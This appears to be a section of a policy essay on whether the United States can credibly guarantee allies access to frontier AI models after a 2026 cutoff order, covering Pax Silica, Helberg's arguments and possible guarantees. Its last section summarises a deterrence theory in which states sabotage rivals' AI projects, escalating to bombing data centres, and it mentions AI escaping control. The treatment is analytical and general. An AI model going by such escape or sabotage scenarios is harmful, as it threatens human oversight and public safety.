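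Suppose the leader gains v in every year that it keeps its promise of access. It could instead threaten a cutoff and extract a one-time concession worth T, after which the ally never trusts it again. Let δ be how much the leader values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Keeping the promise is worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ). The leader keeps its promise as long as this is at least T.

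With v at 4 and δ at 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 20 to the leader. An ally that uses the model lightly can trust the leader because it might concede only 10 to regain access, but an ally that has rebuilt its government around the model might concede 30, which is more than the promise is worth. A sensible ally therefore stops building around the model once T, the concession it would make to regain access, reaches 20, even if both countries would gain from its building more.

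A growing lead makes this worse. The model becomes harder to replace, which raises T. The leader also cares less about next year's goodwill if it expects to be far ahead of everyone by then, which lowers δ. At a δ of 0.5, keeping the promise is worth only 8, so even the lightly dependent ally can no longer rely on the promise, just when the model has become most valuable to it. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), arguing that a state whose power is growing can't credibly promise not to use that power later, and that a declining state may prefer to fight before the balance shifts.

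The assumption that trust never returns is too harsh. Most customers seem to have come back to Anthropic after June 2026, so breaking a promise hurts the leader less than the formula implies, which makes its promise less credible.

A penalty for breaking the promise can make it credible. If the leader would suffer a penalty P, it keeps its word as long as v/(1 − δ) + P is at least T. For the heavily dependent ally, with T at 30, the penalty must be at least 10 when δ is 0.8 and 22 when δ is 0.5. A good guarantee raises P or lowers T, and an ally's own power to retaliate counts towards P.

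### What Washington has offered

Allied leaders raised the subject within days of the June order, at the G7 summit in Evian, France. They discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models, partly to help those partners defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the talks were mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, on the sidelines of a dinner, and that the partners could have been countries or companies. If the partner were a company in Munich, it would keep its access while the German government and all other German companies had none.

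German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted broader access, saying the technology's potential should be available to all countries (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). Governments did not agree on his version or the narrower one. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* calls the talks exploratory.

A week later the EU joined Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and models for AI among friendly countries. The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions access once, saying that its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It doesn't define a trusted partner, set a procedure for withdrawing access or provide a remedy. Just before the line on access, the declaration says that economic security requires reducing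 excessive dependencies, which a European minister could quote to argue for buying less from America.

When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, his first request was for guarantees of future access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that he got none, not even informal ones. The EU did get informal assurances that membership would not oblige it to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines, and France then dropped its objections to joining. Europe thus kept control of its strongest source of leverage but got nothing in exchange for it. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to European technological sovereignty and does not mention access to American models.

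At the same Washington event, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg announced that 35 countries had signed a Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) reports that the declaration favours policies for growth over restrictions, and that it came with $50 million in American foreign assistance and a "Pax Pass" to speed high-value goods through the supply chain. These measures may be useful to a chip supplier, but they don't help a hospital worried about losing a model. Fable 5 was still switched off on the day of the event.

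Allies got access through the companies. By early July the EU was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated with Anthropic over Mythos, and Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But the Commerce Department could still withdraw access at its discretion, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU and the United States also planned a regular dialogue covering frontier models, but a Commission spokesperson said in advance that European legislation was not up for negotiation, which ruled out the concession Washington probably wanted most.

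Washington has meanwhile considered making allies choose between the American AI coalition and a rival Chinese one. In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter saying that a country could not belong to both. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the American declarations. Under the calculation, a country that complied would become more dependent on the United States without receiving a better promise of access.

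### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg argues that allies should not want their own models. If forty governments each build a national champion, he writes, they will spend billions copying last year's breakthrough in markets too small to support even one such company, while American firms invent the next one. He thinks a country should instead use the best available technology and own the "learning loop", the knowledge its companies and institutions accumulate by working with it.

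He gives the example of 5G, where the United States had no company of its own that could build the core of a network. So it bought the equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that run over it.

Helberg has a point about cost, since even the EU's planned spending is far below that of one large American company. His comparison with 5G is weaker, because American operators could buy from Nokia, Ericsson or Samsung, the equipment was in the United States, and Finland had no practical way to coerce the US government. A European company that rents a frontier model has only a few suppliers, all under the US government, which has already switched two models off. Helberg does not discuss this, and Reiners criticises him for ignoring the reasons Europe wants sovereignty. Helberg's argument also implies that guarantees of access would be valuable, because countries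 will specialise, as he recommends, only if they trust each other to keep selling.

Partners appear to have compromised by hedging. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments will join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't".

### European resistance in November

In November the State Department tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

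Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on November 15: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Neither Taiwan nor any EU country was among them, though Taiwan and the EU are the two places the United States depends on most for advanced chips. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign later that week, according to a Financial Times report cited in 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

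The same article describes a very broad declaration. Its "sensitive technologies" include software, materials, know-how and the parts and methods needed to make them, and its "critical infrastructure" covers ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The declaration sets up five working groups but contains no common list of controlled goods or binding export rules. The European complaint about definitions is understandable, because a government that agrees to protect everything in those categories may later hear from Washington that it has agreed to restrict a particular machine.

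*Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, an April 2026 report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, judged a grand agreement on AI unfeasible for the time being. It argued that a narrower deal would serve American interests, because unilateral restrictions push Europe to buy elsewhere and because cooperation could keep exported technology from leaking to China.

### Whether the fear of a kill switch is overblown

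In an October article for the think tank CEPA, Reiners says Europeans misread the June order. He describes it as a hasty response to a reported flaw, made with the only tool officials had. He argues that a White House trying to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to itself than by ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. He adds that officials know the risk of driving buyers away, since they relaxed chip controls on China in 2025 to avoid handing the market to Huawei.

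Others find coercion plausible. In February, before the June order, Foreign Policy's *Europe Is Decoupling From U.S. Tech* (2026) reported that none of the researchers, officials and experts it interviewed thought an American technology cutoff was far-fetched, given that President Trump had already exploited Europe's dependence in trade and defence. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the order reinforced an existing view that Washington is unreliable.

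Reiners is probably right about the motive, since a coercive threat normally comes with a demand and officials asked allies for nothing in June. But a customer needs to know how likely a cutoff is, whatever the cause. A government that cuts off service in a panic is no safer a supplier than one that does so deliberately, and it may be worse, because the customer can't prevent a panic by making concessions. In the earlier calculation, a risk of 5% a year was enough to make a heavy user prepare a substitute, and Reiners does not show that the risk is clearly lower than that.

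Reiners and his opponents agree on more than their argument suggests, since he also wants the United States to guarantee access. He is also right that Washington would give up little by offering a guarantee if it has no intention of cutting off access. The refusal to give Viola even an informal guarantee is therefore some evidence that officials want to keep that option.

### Guarantees that would be hard to break

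A notice period is the simplest guarantee. If Washington had to give 60 days' warning before cutting off access, a customer would have time to move its work and would lose much less. The customer would then have less reason to hedge, and its government would concede less under threat. A developer can't guarantee notice alone, because a government order overrides its contracts. Congress could write the period into export control law, and officials could then act faster only with a new law or an exception. They would insist on an exception for emergencies, and a loosely worded one would allow another order like June's.

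Treaties have the same weakness. Trade agreements usually let a country act to protect its essential security, and the United States holds that each government judges for itself when that applies. A treaty becomes harder to break if the other side can respond quickly. The EU's June tariff laws already let the Commission suspend trade concessions if Washington breaks their deal. If that deal also covered access to AI models, the EU could respond to a cutoff in the same way. This would hurt American exporters with supporters in Congress, though a future president might still decide to cut off access.

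If an American company runs a model on servers in Frankfurt, the US government can order it to stop, as the French AI and Digital Council warned. But no US order could turn off a working copy of the weights that a German operator held and could run without contacting the developer. This is the only way of hosting models on allied soil that does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. The developer would fear theft and would probably insist on sealed hardware and its own inspectors. The United States could also stop sending updates, and the copy would become outdated, so it would suit hospitals and power grids better than researchers who need the newest model.

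Chicago Policy Review expects a tiered system in which close allies get better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees than other countries. It compares this to arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself. But a supplier can weaken or withdraw a hosted model at any time, while a fighter aircraft hardly changes after delivery.

Tiers make the leader's promises much more credible because the leader gives up little by keeping them. It can sell allies last year's model and keep nearly all of its lead. However, tiers also make small punishments easy. Few presidents would cut Japan off entirely, but one might well delay its next model by three months over a dispute about cars. Published criteria for moving a country between tiers would limit this if officials had to follow them.

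Joint security reviews would address the cause of the June order. If allied experts saw the evidence of a dangerous flaw, they could suggest a fix, or at least understand why access had to stop. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for roughly this when he told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process instead of having controls imposed on them. But reviewers who have no say in the decision can only warn their government. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5, yet Britain got no exemption from the June order.

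Shared ownership of computing power would give allies something they could withhold immediately. ICLE's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*, from an American law and economics centre, argues that large computing capacity on European soil would create mutual dependence and strengthen Europe's hand in talks over access. If an American developer kept a fifth of its research chips in data centres that European governments partly owned, losing them would slow its research by about 10% under Greenblatt's equation, starting the same day. This would hurt the developer less than a cutoff would hurt an ally, but it would take effect much faster than anything the Netherlands could do with lithography machines. The developer would have to agree to put important work there, and each new batch of chips would need Washington's approval. European governments would also have to convince investors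 that they would use this power only in response to a cutoff.

These designs work better together. An ally could accept a somewhat older model, hold a copy it can run independently for essential services, and rely on notice and a trade penalty for the rest. An article in Chicago Policy Review proposes making the arrangement reciprocal, with allies adopting common cybersecurity standards, reporting incidents, checking who uses the models and limiting their transfer to others. Washington would then lose a security benefit if it broke the deal, which would give it more reason each year to keep it. Reciprocity would do little in the hardest case, where a leader expects a decisive advantage soon and stops caring about later years, leaving the ally with only its local copy.

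### When excluded states try to stop the leader

A state that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage, and can't trust any promise about how the rival will use it, might try to stop the rival from gaining it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

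*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that one country's bid for sole control of superintelligent AI threatens every other country, whether the bid succeeds or the AI escapes control. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage it. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, move on to open attacks on power plants or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, the threat should deter any country from making the attempt. In the paper's view, something like this balance already exists. It recommends that governments stabilise the balance by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and giving each other ways to check what happens inside them.

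Critics doubt that the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) and RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). One problem is detecting the danger in time. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a dangerous step in AI research may look like routine work in a data centre. This objection has grown stronger since 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their strongest models to themselves and better algorithms have let Anthropic advance the frontier with fairly modest training runs. A rival watching for one enormous training run could miss a dangerous advance entirely.

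Sabotage may also achieve too little. Ruining a training run delays a developer by only weeks or months, and the developer can keep copies of its weights and spread its work over many sites. The attacker risks war with a nuclear power. Under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires it to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against something that has not yet harmed anyone. A frontrunner that expected such a strike might hide its work and speed it up.

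Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. Nuclear powers have never drawn exact red lines either, and even a modest chance of losing a hundred-billion-dollar data centre could make a government more willing to negotiate. This argument is more convincing as a reason for the two largest powers to talk than as a prediction that either would hold back.

The theory concerns hostile great powers, above all China and Russia, and applies poorly to allies. Germany or Japan would not bomb an American data centre, and a covert cyberattack would endanger the alliance that protects them. Allies could instead stop supplying the leader by refusing to service lithography machines, sell memory or power American data centres on their territory. These steps are legal, visible and reversible, so they carry much less risk of war, but they are slow. Allies acting together could considerably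 delay a decisive lead that took several years to form. If it took four months, their only useful leverage would be the data centres they host, and American companies would have had little reason to put their most important research there.

Allies could also suffer from sabotage by other countries. A data centre in Norway or Abu Dhabi that trained American frontier models would be a target for anyone trying to stop their development, and would be less risky to attack than a site inside the United States. A host government that accepts this risk has a strong claim to guaranteed access, and should ask for it before the chips arrive.
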